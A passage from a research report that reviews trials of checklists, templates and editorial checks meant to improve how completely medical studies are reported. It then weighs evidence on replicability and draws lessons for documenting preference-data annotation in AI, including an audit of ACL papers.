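One of these, the WebCONSORT trial (Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues, 2016, *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*), involved 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a checklist. When authors revised a manuscript, the journal sent them to a website that randomly assigned them to one of two versions. One produced a flow diagram and a checklist tailored to their type of trial, and the other produced only the flow diagram. The researchers then scored the revised papers on the most important and worst-reported items. Authors who received the checklist reported 51% of these items and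 the others 47%, a difference that chance could explain (95% confidence interval −2 to 10 percentage points).

The researchers assigned 324 manuscripts but could analyse only 197. Most of the others did not report a randomised trial, although the journals had been told to send only manuscripts that did. The loss made the result less precise, but the interval still excludes the 15-point gain that Hopewell and colleagues had hoped for. They suggest that the combined checklist was too long, came too late and did not explain how to satisfy each item. In almost a quarter of cases, authors had also described their trial incorrectly and so received the wrong checklist.

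A much larger trial tested a compulsory checklist for animal research. Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. Half the authors had to complete an ARRIVE checklist and give the page that covered each item. The researchers assessed the 672 accepted papers, and none complied fully.

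Full compliance is a strict standard. ARRIVE has 38 parts, and an author with a 90% chance of satisfying each one independently would satisfy all of them less than 2% of the time. The median paper satisfied 39.5% of relevant parts with the request and 36.8% without it, a difference of about one part. Only the description of the animals' living conditions clearly improved, from 52% of papers to 74%. The request also added about three days to the time manuscripts spent in the editorial office.

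The checklist was nominally compulsory, but nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts, and authors who ignored two requests for a checklist could still proceed to peer review. About 9% of the accepted papers in the checklist group had no checklist.

Another approach is to ask peer reviewers to look for missing information. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) presents two trials in which some reviewers received an email describing ten important and often neglected items. Among 243 published reports of medical trials, authors covered 69.3% of the items when reviewers had received the email and 66.6% when they had not. Among 178 published protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Reviewers may have ignored the email, or authors may have ignored the reviewers, but we can't tell which from the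 published papers. Speich and colleagues also point out that reviewers are usually experts on a paper's subject and may know no more about reporting guidelines than its authors.

All these interventions came after authors had written a draft. In the GRReaT trial, reported in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) tried to reach authors earlier. They sent 65 authors a Word template with the guideline's items under the right headings and links to examples. Another 65 received only a recommendation to use the guideline. The researchers offered everyone a free expert check of the finished manuscript, hoping this would keep them in the trial.

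The trial left open whether templates work. Only 41 authors returned a manuscript, and the researchers could use 37 of the manuscripts. Authors with the template fully covered 57% of items, compared with 50% for authors without it, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 5 percentage points worse to 18 points better. Authors who finish a manuscript and send it to researchers for checking are probably more conscientious than most.

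An earlier experiment with a writing tool called COBWEB was more encouraging. Students wrote parts of a paper from a published protocol, and their reporting was more complete when they used the tool. But they wrote in an organised session, without the distractions of a real project.

### When someone checks the paper

The clearest improvement came from a small trial at *BMJ Open*. In *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 24 manuscripts that already had a CONSORT checklist. For half, a doctoral student who knew CONSORT well compared the manuscript with eight core items and listed what was missing. The student might typically ask the authors to state who did not know which treatment each patient received, instead of just calling the trial "double-blind". The editor sent the list to the authors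 with the ordinary peer reviews.

After revision, manuscripts with the extra check covered an average of 7.0 of the eight items, compared with 5.7 for the others. Adjusting for the quality of the original manuscripts gives a gain of 1.43 items (95% confidence interval: 0.31 to 2.58). Six of the nine manuscripts that went through both the check and a revision covered all eight items. Only one manuscript in the other group did, and it had already covered all eight before revision.

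The journal rejected six of the 24 manuscripts, so these had no revised version to score. Blanco and colleagues estimated their final scores by subtracting the original score from 8, so a rejected manuscript that originally scored 2 counted as a 6. They reasoned that rejecting a badly reported trial is a success for the journal, but this is an odd way to measure how completely authors report. Leaving out the six manuscripts raises the gain to 1.75 items. Under the most pessimistic assumptions the gain falls to almost zero, but these assume that all three rejected manuscripts in the ordinary group would have reached a perfect score, which no revised manuscript in that group did.

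The completeness figures for all the trials are below. The items differed from trial to trial, so comparisons make sense only within a row.

| Trial | Intervention | Manuscripts assigned / analysed | Completeness with it | Completeness without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopewell and colleagues (WebCONSORT) | Tailored checklist at revision | 324 / 197 | 51% | 47% |
| Hair and colleagues | Compulsory checklist that nobody checked | 1,689 / 672 | 39.5% (median) | 36.8% (median) |
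| Blanco and colleagues | Expert's list of missing information | 24 / 24, six with estimated scores | 7.0 of 8 items | 5.7 of 8 items |
| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | Reminder to peer reviewers | 510 / 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% |
| Speich and colleagues, protocols | Reminder to peer reviewers | 245 / 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% |
| Struthers and colleagues (GRReaT) | Writing template | 130 / 37 | 57% | 50% |

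In the *BMJ Open* trial, a student read each manuscript and told the authors exactly what it lacked, in a letter they had to answer if they wanted to publish. This specific feedback is the most plausible explanation for the better result. Timing can't explain it, since WebCONSORT also reached authors at revision, and neither can a short list, since the reminder to reviewers had only ten items. However, the student's requests covered the same eight items that the assessors later scored, so the trial shows that authors will add what someone asks for, but the rest of the paper may not have improved.

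Other evidence that checking manuscripts helps is suggestive. In an earlier trial at a single journal, an additional reviewer checked manuscripts against reporting guidelines. Speich and colleagues group it with the *BMJ Open* trial as showing a strong improvement, but Blanco and colleagues, whose team included the earlier trial's lead researcher, call its effect slightly positive and smaller than hypothesised. In the GRReaT trial, 19 authors answered a follow-up survey. Eighteen of them had received their expert feedback before submitting to a journal, and all 18 said they had changed the manuscript because of it.

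The Nature journals fit this explanation less well, because their authors completed the checklist themselves. Perhaps authors take a checklist more seriously when a journal is deciding whether to publish their paper. The Nature checklist was also shorter than ARRIVE, but still only about one paper in six in these journals covered all four main points.

The doctoral student spent an average of 87 minutes checking each manuscript, which works out to about an hour for every additional item that authors reported.

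### What a completed checklist shows

An editor could rely on the checklist alone if authors filled it in accurately. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and Cobo, 2018) compared checklists with papers for 12 randomly chosen trials from three journals that publish authors' checklists. Six of the trials needed a special version of CONSORT, for instance because they had assigned whole clinics instead of individual patients, and none of the six used it. Of the six trials with the right checklist, only one had a checklist that matched its paper on all six items examined.

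In one case, authors indicated that they had described allocation concealment. They wrote that they had made a card for each possible order of the tests and picked one "blindly" for each participant. A reader can't tell from this whether someone could have put a card back and picked another.

Some of the inconsistencies were less serious, since Blanco and colleagues also counted cases where the information was in a different part of the paper from the one named on the checklist. This can easily happen when authors revise. With only 12 papers, the true share of accurate checklists could plausibly be as high as 38%. Even so, a completed checklist is weak evidence that the information is in the paper, and it may do harm if it reassures editors who would otherwise have looked.

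### Why authors don't follow guidelines

Harwood, Albury and colleagues (2026), in *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully*, brought together qualitative studies of researchers' experiences with guidelines, including studies from Chinese and Latin American databases. They identified many influences on adherence, despite what they call a "paucity of evidence", and recommend that developers address these influences when writing or revising guidelines.

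Harwood's doctoral thesis covers the same question in more detail. In the *Discussion* chapter, Harwood counts 32 influences on whether authors discover, find, understand and apply guidelines. The first entry in an appendix, *Consolidated list of influences needing to change*, is that researchers may not know what a reporting guideline is. Some have never heard the term, and others may think "reporting" means a formal duty, such as sending progress reports to a funder. Struthers and colleagues mention that authors may also lack time or motivation, or find the checklist but not its accompanying explanations and examples.

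Small losses at each stage add up. If 80% of authors discover that a guideline exists, 80% of those find the right one, 80% of those understand it and 80% of those apply it, only 41% of authors will use it properly. Explaining the items better would help only the authors who had already found the right guideline.

These reasons are mostly self-reported, so they are a better guide to what might help than to how much it would help. Workshops and focus groups for the thesis produced 128 ideas for change, according to the abstract published by NDORMS, a medical research department at Oxford. Harwood chose to redesign the guidelines and EQUATOR's website.

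### Lessons for an annotation guideline

An annotation guideline should reach developers before they collect any data, ideally while they are planning the pilot and negotiating with vendors. Medical authors who forgot to describe allocation concealment can usually add a sentence at revision, but developers can't recover discarded labels or the dates of instruction changes by then if they never stored them. This recommendation rests more on that difference than on trial evidence, since GRReaT was inconclusive and the 2019 review found no evaluated intervention at the stage of teaching, grant writing or protocol writing.

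**A short list of required items** also makes sense, with a longer optional list for those who want it. The evidence for this is indirect. People complain about long checklists, and the one successful check covered eight items. But the reminder to reviewers was just as short and had little effect, so cutting a list to ten items won't make authors follow it.

The form of an item may also affect whether researchers report it. In the nutrition trials, 95% of papers reported how many participants remained at each stage, which the CONSORT guidelines recommend showing in a diagram. Far fewer described how the researchers had concealed assignments, which takes a few sentences to explain. Numbers may just be easier to report, with or without a diagram. Even so, a ready-made table for the number of people and labels at each stage of annotation would be easy to provide.

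Someone has to check each paper, and at 87 minutes per paper, checking 500 dataset papers would take 725 hours. A conference could check only the papers it is about to accept, or a random tenth of all 500, which would take about 73 hours. Authors would need to know that acceptance depends on answering the checkers' requests. Language models could probably do some of the checking, but the trials above tested human checkers, so a conference should compare the two before relying on a model.

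Developers should test reporting guidelines with users before publishing them. In the *PLOS ONE* trial, pairs of trained reviewers agreed closely on whether a paper's title named the species of animal (an agreement coefficient of 0.90). But they agreed no more often than they would by chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test (−0.03). Authors can't be expected to know whether their paper satisfies an item if trained reviewers can't agree on it. In the GRReaT trial, the two experts needed an average of at least an hour per manuscript to settle their disagreements, which often arose because the guideline was ambiguous.

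The 2010 version of CONSORT told researchers to report, "If done", who was blinded. Blanco, Biggane and Cobo suspected that this wording led some researchers who hadn't used blinding to say nothing about it, and proposed deleting "If done". The corresponding item in the 2025 version no longer includes the phrase.

Developers of an annotation guideline could find such problems by asking two people to apply a draft to the same 20 dataset papers. The two people would probably disagree often on "Does the paper describe the instructions adequately?" and less often on "Does the paper link to the full instructions?" Authors would also know from the second question what they need to provide.

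A reporting guideline for annotation also needs an open licence, so that anyone can copy it into a submission form, a contract or a dataset template. Struthers and colleagues could not build templates for some common types of study because about half of medical reporting guidelines have licences that restrict reuse.

### Where annotation differs from medical trials

The *BMJ Open* check worked when authors needed an editor's approval, but a company can put a preference dataset on a public website without asking anyone. Conferences have some power over datasets that come with a paper. For other datasets, pressure to report more would have to come from the websites that host them, from customers, or from researchers who decline to use badly documented data. None of the trials tested that kind of pressure.

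Medical researchers usually know how they ran their trial, but dataset developers may depend on a vendor that withholds details about how the data were annotated. A reporting guideline for annotation therefore has to allow "not disclosed by the vendor" as an answer.

Clinical trials resemble one another more than annotation projects do. Most trials compare two groups, and readers of nearly all of them need to know how the researchers assigned people to those groups. In annotation, whether details such as annotators' political views matter depends on the task, so a guideline needs more items that apply only to some projects. Authors may misjudge which items apply to them, since authors in the medical studies often chose the wrong version of CONSORT. Plain yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you claim that the annotators represent a population?", might work better than asking authors to classify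 their project.

The reasons for including each item are also less well established than in medical guidelines. It is easy to explain how poor allocation concealment can spoil a trial, but for several details of annotation, such as bonuses, the best evidence comes from other kinds of online work and may not apply to preference data. An annotation guideline should state how strong the evidence is for each item, and its developers should be ready to drop items that turn out not to matter.

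Annotation is easier to check than a medical trial in one respect. If a preference dataset includes annotator identifiers, a short program can count the annotators, each annotator's labels and the repeated items, and compare the totals with those in the paper. A reviewer of a medical trial usually has only the manuscript, and CONSORT had no item on access to participants' data until 2025. Developers can also update a dataset's documentation after release. If a user asks how they handled ties, they can add the answer to the dataset's page, where later users can see it.

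## Whether fuller reporting makes results more replicable

Supporters of reporting guidelines often argue that they make research easier to replicate. Harwood and colleagues, for example, write that when information is missing, "researchers cannot replicate". The argument depends on three links:

1. A guideline leads authors to report more.
2. Fuller reporting lets other people repeat the method.
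3. Repeating the method gives the same result.

Medical reporting guidelines improve reporting modestly, and mostly when someone checks the paper. Blanco and colleagues noted in 2019 that most guidelines had never been tested for this effect. There is good evidence that missing details stop people from repeating a study, although a full description isn't always enough to repeat it. The evidence that well-described studies give more consistent results is much weaker.

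Researchers could test whether a reporting guideline makes results more replicable by randomly assigning some authors to follow one, checking that they comply, and having independent teams repeat all the studies to compare how often the results match in each group. No study seems to have done this, and the effect might be too small to detect at a realistic cost. Suppose a guideline raises the share of fully described studies from 30% to 50%. Suppose also that repeats succeed 60% of the time with a full description and 50% of the time when the team has to guess some details. The overall success rate would rise only from 53% to 55%, and researchers would have to repeat about 9,700 studies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

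### Repeating systematic reviews

A systematic review searches for all the studies on a question under fixed rules, and a meta-analysis combines their results into one estimate. In theory, anyone who follows the same rules should get the same answer. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 10 reviews of medical treatments. Two information specialists repeated the database searches. Two experienced reviewers then decided which studies qualified, extracted the data and recalculated the first meta-analysis in each review. None of the four saw the original results until they had finished.

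For 43 searches, the original reviewers had published the number of records they found. One specialist's total differed from the published number by more than 10% in 58% of these searches, and the other's in 49%. The specialists' totals also differed from each other by more than 10% in 31% of searches, even though both followed the same published instructions. Likely causes included unreported search settings and differences between database platforms.

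At first, eight of the ten meta-analyses were not fully replicable, meaning the estimate or the width of its confidence interval differed from the original by more than 10%. After the team looked at the original results, traced the discrepancies and corrected its own mistakes, five were still not fully replicable. The remaining differences came mainly from vague rules about which studies and results to include and the original reviewers' errors in extracting data.

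These differences seldom affected the conclusions. One meta-analysis initially changed in statistical significance, but after the corrections, none changed in significance or direction. But when Hamilton and colleagues handled some doubtful data differently, one result lost its significance and another reversed direction. With only ten reviews, finding no changes is still compatible with a true rate as high as 28%.

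The one initial change in significance came from a single missing detail. The study's coordinator had not told the team repeating the work about a limit on how long studies followed their patients, so the team made the wrong decision about one study. The discrepancy disappeared once the team knew about the limit.

Hamilton and colleagues chose the ten reviews from a sample of 300. To qualify, a review had to report its full search strategies, the number of records each search found, and the data from each study in the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis also had to contain no more than ten studies. Because all ten reviews were well reported, the results show how much variation remains among such reviews, but not whether they replicate better than badly reported ones.

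### Guessing what a paper left out

A larger project, REPEAT, did include studies with gaps in their reporting. Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data*, took 250 papers that used insurance claims or doctors' records to study medical treatments, and rated how clearly each described its methods. The team then repeated 150 of the studies in the same databases without looking at the original results. Because the data were the same, this tested reproducibility rather than replicability.

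Only three of the 250 papers gave enough detail for the team to avoid making assumptions. Even so, most of the repeated results were close to the originals. The correlation between the original and repeated effects was 0.85, and in half of the studies that compared treatments, the original effect was between 0.9 and 1.1 times the repeated one. Across these studies, that ratio ranged from 0.3 to 2.1, and in 18% of them the two effects pointed in opposite directions.

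Some reporting gaps made a large difference. One breast cancer paper reported that 97% of patients scored zero on a standard index of other illnesses, but the team found only 12%. The paper had used a "modified" index without explaining the change. The team guessed that the modified index left out cancer itself, but that raised the figure only to 74%.

No single reporting item predicted how closely a study's results could be reproduced. Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues attribute the ten worst mismatches to a mix of missing details, contradictory descriptions and updated databases. This is weak evidence that fuller reporting helps, because nearly all the papers lacked details, including those whose results the team reproduced closely.

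A missing detail matters only if the team guesses wrong and the error affects the result. Specialists can often guess correctly when a field has standard methods, which may explain why reporting made so little measurable difference. Testing one item at a time could also miss the combined effect of several gaps, and three complete papers are too few to compare with the rest. Guessing is probably harder for preference data because there is no standard practice for details such as whether annotators were supposed to favour short answers, so a reader can't infer them when a paper omits them.

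### Missing laboratory protocols

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from 53 influential papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that none of the experiments was described fully enough to write a protocol without asking the original authors. Some papers left out how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse, or how many days later they took measurements.

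The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For 32%, they gave no useful help or didn't reply. The project eventually completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. Missing methods were only one obstacle. Some authors would not share materials, and the team could not obtain any original data for 68% of the experiments.

The team's complete, detailed protocols did not solve the problem either. Other scientists reviewed them before the team started, but 67% still needed changes once the laboratory work began. One likely reason is that researchers carry out many laboratory steps from personal experience and never write them down, which *Two years into the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* reports from a similar project. Annotation projects have unwritten steps too, such as answers to annotators' questions in a chat room.

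The cancer project gives strong evidence that poor reporting prevents people from repeating experiments. It gives weaker evidence about whether better reporting leads to matching results, because the team could only complete experiments for which it had filled in the missing details.

### Repeating human evaluations of AI text

In natural language processing (NLP), researchers often ask people to rate or compare texts from several AI systems to find out which system is best. These evaluations resemble preference data more closely than the rest of this evidence does. ReproHum, a British-funded project, aimed to learn what makes such evaluations replicable, but it first had to find some that it could repeat.

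Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, started with 177 papers from a leading conference and its associated journal. They excluded papers with no new human evaluation and those whose evaluation would cost too much to repeat or need rare experts, which left 116. Fewer than 5% of these had enough public information for someone to repeat the evaluation. In 59 papers, even the number of participants was unclear.

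The researchers then emailed all 116 papers' authors. Only 39% replied, and 20 supplied enough information to continue. Those who replied but couldn't help had usually changed jobs, and nobody had kept the files. A dataset's documentation therefore needs to be complete at release, because the people who could fill the gaps may soon lose access to the information.

*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate check of 20 randomly chosen papers, which also gave a figure of 5%. There was only one paper for which the researchers found both the texts and the screen or form that annotators had used. Only three of the 26 experiments in these papers were described clearly enough for readers to tell whether annotators had received detailed instructions or worked examples.

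ReproHum selected six experiments to repeat and initially found flaws in five. By the time Thomson, Reiter and Belz described them in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, they had found flaws in every experiment they selected. Some researchers had given annotators texts from the wrong systems to judge, and some had excluded participants without a rule. A reporting guideline can expose the second problem if it includes a question about the exclusion rule. It is less likely to expose the first, because authors who don't know about the mistake will describe the texts they meant to use. Outsiders could find it if the authors published the files that annotators saw.

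### Whether well-described evaluations replicated better

The flaws made exact repeats pointless, so ReproHum decided to standardise experiments, correct them where necessary, and have two laboratories repeat each one. It shared the results through ReproNLP, a series of exercises in which research teams repeat evaluations. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) describe the fifth round, which they expect to be the last, in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*.

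The original authors had supplied very detailed information for this round. Where something was still unclear, the organisers agreed on one solution for every laboratory repeating that experiment. The eight repeats covered six evaluations:

| What annotators judged | Annotators (original / repeats) | Variation in scores | Pairs of systems in the same order as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of four summaries for informativeness | 7 / 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
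| Which of two rewritten texts was closer in meaning to the original | unknown / 120 / 120 | 4 | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers, from 1 to 5 | 5 / 5 | 26 | 3 of 3 |
| How well a sentence preserved the original meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 / 6 | 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Which of two summaries was better overall | 4 / 4 / 4 | 34 | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Whether a scientific definition contained an error | 2 / 2 | 59 | 1 of 3 |

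The variation is the standard deviation of a system's scores across the original and the repeats, as a percentage of their average, with a correction for small samples. Belz and colleagues treat values up to about 10 as good and values above about 30 as poor. (Figures based on one repeat and on two are not exactly comparable.)

Scores can change without affecting the conclusion. In the repeat of the readability test, annotators gave every system a lower score but ranked the systems in the same order. In the repeat of the test of preserved meaning, the system that had originally come first came last, so detailed information was not enough to guarantee a similar result.

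The 2025 round can't show whether better descriptions help, because all six evaluations were well described. Three of the six kept their rankings of systems, whereas none of the earlier repeats reviewed in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* preserved the full ranking on every quality judged. We can't attribute this difference to better descriptions, because the tasks and systems also differed, and each 2025 experiment covered only one quality, which made it easier to preserve every ranking.

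The organisers found clearer patterns in how researchers had designed the evaluations. Across 26 sets of results from 2023 to 2025, those with at least seven annotators had a variation below 23, with one exception. Comparisons between systems averaged a variation of about 16, and direct ratings about 23. Scales with few options also had low variation, while the two highest variations came from asking annotators to count things in a text. These patterns are only suggestive, since the evaluations differed in many ways and the organisers looked for patterns after seeing the results.

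The size of the original difference may also affect whether a result replicates. In psychology, *Challenging the N-Heuristic* found that larger effects replicated somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.21), while the number of participants made no difference. Similarly, a large gap between two AI systems should be more likely than a small one to reappear with different annotators.

A single failed repeat does not prove that the original result was wrong. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) studied methods for judging replications in a project that had repeated 274 findings from the social sciences. They concluded that one original study and one repeat often contain too little information for a definite verdict. The summary comparison illustrates this, since two laboratories repeated it with four annotators each, and one confirmed the winner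 while the other reversed the result.

To help decide between conflicting results, the ReproNLP organisers asked several language models to do the annotators' task. On the scientific definitions, the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original annotators, so the organisers think the repeat is more likely to be the outlier. That is plausible because the repeat had only two annotators, but the models and the original annotators could have made the same mistakes.

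### Why two collections of preference data may differ

Even if a developer publishes every detail of a preference dataset and another team follows the description exactly, the new labels could differ from the old ones for several reasons.

**The annotators are different people.** Suppose, as in the earlier example, that individual rates of choosing the longer response have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If two projects each recruit 40 people at random from the same pool and divide the work equally, their overall rates could differ by 6 points by chance. In *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025) also mention the sample of items as a source of variation between otherwise identical experiments.

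People change their answers. In the small retest described earlier, participants repeated only 68% of their choices after three days. Different people usually agree less often than that, so two datasets with one judgment per pair could differ on a third of the pairs or more. Overall averages should be more stable, because many of the changes cancel out.

**The pool of annotators changes over time.** In a parallel case from medicine, REPEAT reran a study of deaths among people taking benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, and found 13 to 16 more deaths per 100 patients per year than the original. The database had the same name, but its provider had since added older and sicker patients and more information about deaths. A vendor's workforce can change in a similar way, and annotators may also want different things from a chatbot after using one for a few years.

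If a team collects new responses, they may differ from the originals. The developer may have withdrawn or updated the models, and even the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Reusing the published responses avoids this problem, but the new labels then don't measure preferences between current models' responses.

Some of these differences are informative. If people's preferences have changed, a repeat that gives the old result would be misleading. Close agreement can also mislead, because two projects that both tell annotators to favour short answers will both find that annotators prefer them. Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues found the same problem in medicine, where clear descriptions let them reproduce results along with the flaws in them.

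### How reporting helps to explain a difference

When results don't match, good documentation still helps researchers find out why. Hamilton and colleagues could trace many of their discrepancies to a particular search setting, inclusion rule or mistake. REPEAT was less successful with a study of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. The paper stated that the researchers had counted only patients' main hospital diagnoses, but cited a method that counted any diagnosis. The original effect was 0.6 times the repeated one when the REPEAT team counted only main diagnoses, and 1.4 times when it counted all diagnoses. Neither version matched, and the cause is still unknown.

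It also helps if both teams record their methods in the same format. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) presents a form with 29 questions about an experiment and 17 more about each quality that annotators judge. Teams in a 2021 exercise completed it for both original and repeated evaluations, so the organisers could easily compare them and look for sources of variation. The teams found the form took considerable work, so Shimorina and Belz began preparing a version that would take half the effort.

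A second team collecting preference data can learn more if its annotators also judge some of the original pairs. Suppose the longer response won 62% of the time in the original dataset but wins only 54% of the time in the new one. If the new annotators also judge 500 randomly chosen pairs from the original dataset and the longer response wins 61% of those, this suggests that they favor longer responses about as much as the original annotators did, and that the change comes mostly from the new prompts or responses. If the longer response won only 54% of the original pairs, the annotators or the way they worked would be the more likely cause.

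The choice of pairs alone gives the comparison a margin of error of about 4 points, and differences between annotators increase it. The comparison also works only if the original developer has published the responses, the full instructions and the permitted answers. Otherwise the second team may unknowingly change the question and mistake the effect for a change in people's preferences.

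## What AI papers and developers report now

If a research team gets different results from an earlier team, it can find out why only if the earlier team published enough about how it collected its data. Researchers have proposed several formats for reporting this information since 2018, and a recent audit measured how much of it conference papers include. Commercial developers disclose much less than these papers do, and their reports from 2025 include less than those from 2022 and 2023.

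### What existing formats cover

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, in which authors describe the annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets the same year, a longer questionnaire for datasets of any kind. Most of the questions are about the data, but authors must also state who collected the data and how much they were paid.

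CrowdWorkSheets, which researchers at Google published in 2022, is for documenting crowdsourced annotation. Authors who use it report the exact instructions, describe the annotators and their pay, and explain how individual answers became final labels. The Human Evaluation Datasheet, described in the last section, is for studies in which people judge a system's output.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conferences on language technology, introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022. Authors complete it when they submit a paper, and those who used annotators state whether they reported the full instructions, recruitment and pay, consent, ethical review, and the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics.

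Medicine already has a reporting guideline that covers annotation for language models. TRIPOD-LLM, published in 2025, extends an older guideline for studies of medical prediction models. Three of its items apply if a study involved annotation:

- 8a: how the text was labelled, with the specific guidelines and examples;
- 8b: the number of annotators, the share of the data that more than one of them labelled, and how far they agreed;
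- 8c: the annotators' background and experience, or the characteristics of any model that did the labelling.

| Format | Recruitment | Instructions | Pay | Demographics | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Datasheets | Type of worker | General description of labelling | Yes | No | No |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human Evaluation Datasheet | Yes | Yes | Only whether annotators were paid | Open question | Yes |
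| ACL checklist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| TRIPOD-LLM, items 8a–8c | No | Yes | No | Background and experience | Yes |

CrowdWorkSheets has the widest coverage, but TRIPOD-LLM is more precise about annotator agreement. Following item 8b would show, for example, whether an agreement coefficient came from only a small part of the data. Item 8c is also useful now that models do much of the labelling. But TRIPOD-LLM is for health research, and authors could follow its annotation items without reporting how they recruited or paid annotators.

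A "yes" in the table means only that authors must address the subject. They could answer a question about recruitment by naming a platform, without mentioning that most candidates failed a screening test. None of the six formats explicitly requires a count of people and labels at each stage, or the dates on which instructions changed.

### An audit of 2,667 annotation tasks

To measure what papers report, Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main ACL venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms, such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation". They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to identify the annotation tasks in each paper and fill in a form with 26 categories for each task. The resulting data cover 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers. Counting tasks separately matters because a paper might describe in detail the students who labelled its dataset but barely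 mention the people who evaluated its model.

To test this method, the researchers filled in the same form by hand for 72 tasks in 41 other papers. At least two people read each paper and then settled their differences. Gemini matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, with an average agreement coefficient of 0.61. Before discussion, the human readers matched one another 79.2% of the time, with a coefficient of 0.59. Gemini is therefore about as reliable as one careful reader. Kunilovskaya and colleagues see the readers' disagreements partly as evidence that papers describe annotation unclearly.

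Papers most often reported how the annotators were recruited (90.4% of tasks), their expertise (86.5%) and the number of items they judged (86.0%). Far fewer released usable guidelines (34.1%), stated the annotators' language proficiency (24.0%) or described any training (18.7%).

The two highest figures, for recruitment and expertise, overstate how much papers disclosed. A paper counted as reporting recruitment if it identified the annotators as crowdworkers, authors, students or some other group, even if it didn't mention the size of the pool or a screening test. For expertise, the published counts show that about 40% of all tasks counted as reported because they were classed as needing no special knowledge. Only about 47% of all tasks came with a description of the annotators' expertise.

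In the same counts, a specific pay rate was reported for 28% of tasks, the annotators' gender for 6% and their age for 5%. About 60% of tasks had no reported agreement coefficient, and 76% had no stated method for resolving disagreements. Some of these tasks had only one annotator per item, so they needed neither.

Gemini's reliability varied by category, with a coefficient of 0.78 for pay rates but only 0.43 for released guidelines and 0.38 for recruitment. The low coefficient for recruitment matters less than it seems to, because confusing students with crowdworkers lowers it without changing the share of papers that report something. The figure for guidelines is less certain, because Gemini had to judge whether someone could realistically repeat the task from the published material, which human readers also found hard (0.33).

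Rates across the field may be lower, since authors who mention annotators in an abstract probably describe them more fully than other authors do. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared their sample with a random one from the same venues and found no consistent bias, although a few categories differed by more than 15 percentage points.

Throughout the eight years, authors who used annotators to build a dataset reported considerably more than authors who used them to evaluate a model. The second group more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality control. When a paper's main claim is that people preferred its model, readers can't interpret that claim without knowing who those people were.

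The audit also suggests an affordable way to check papers. Using Gemini cost €8,300, or about €3 per task, compared with nearly €90 per task for human readers. At that price, a conference could run a model on every submission and have people check only the answers where the model is known to be unreliable.

### Whether the ACL checklist made a difference

For each task, Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated the share of applicable details that the paper reported. They then looked for an effect of the checklist using an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the years before a change, extends it forward, and compares it with what happened. The model allows for both a sudden jump at the change and a different slope afterwards.

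Suppose papers reported 40% of details in 2018 and 3 points more each year, reaching 49% in 2021. If that trend had continued, they would have reported 52% in 2022 and 61% in 2025. If the real figures are 53% and 56%, reporting jumped 1 point above the trend in 2022 and then grew more slowly than before.

The actual results followed a similar pattern. Reporting improved steadily until 2021, rose modestly above the trend in 2022, and then improved more slowly. The researchers found no evidence that the checklist immediately and substantially improved reporting.

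This slowdown doesn't prove that the checklist failed. The old trend covers only four years, and a percentage can't keep rising at the same rate forever, so growth might have slowed anyway. The checklist might have prevented a worse slowdown. It is equally possible that the checklist had no effect and the small rise in 2022 had another cause. The checklist was based on one that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, introduced in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. ACL venues also adopted the checklist on different schedules, so the change has no single date.

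The large increase in model evaluations after 2022 seems unlikely to explain why reporting levelled off. Authors describe evaluations poorly, so the increase could have lowered the average, but reporting levelled off at about the same time for both evaluations and new datasets.

A comparison with similar venues that had no checklist would give better evidence, as it did in the study of the Nature journals. The individual details offer another clue:

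| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | On the checklist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% | Yes |
| Specific pay rate | 18.1% | 31.8% | Yes |
| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | Yes |
| Annotators' country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | Yes |
| Number of annotators | 49.5% | 68.4% | No |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% | No |
| Method for resolving disagreement | 22.6% | 24.4% | No |
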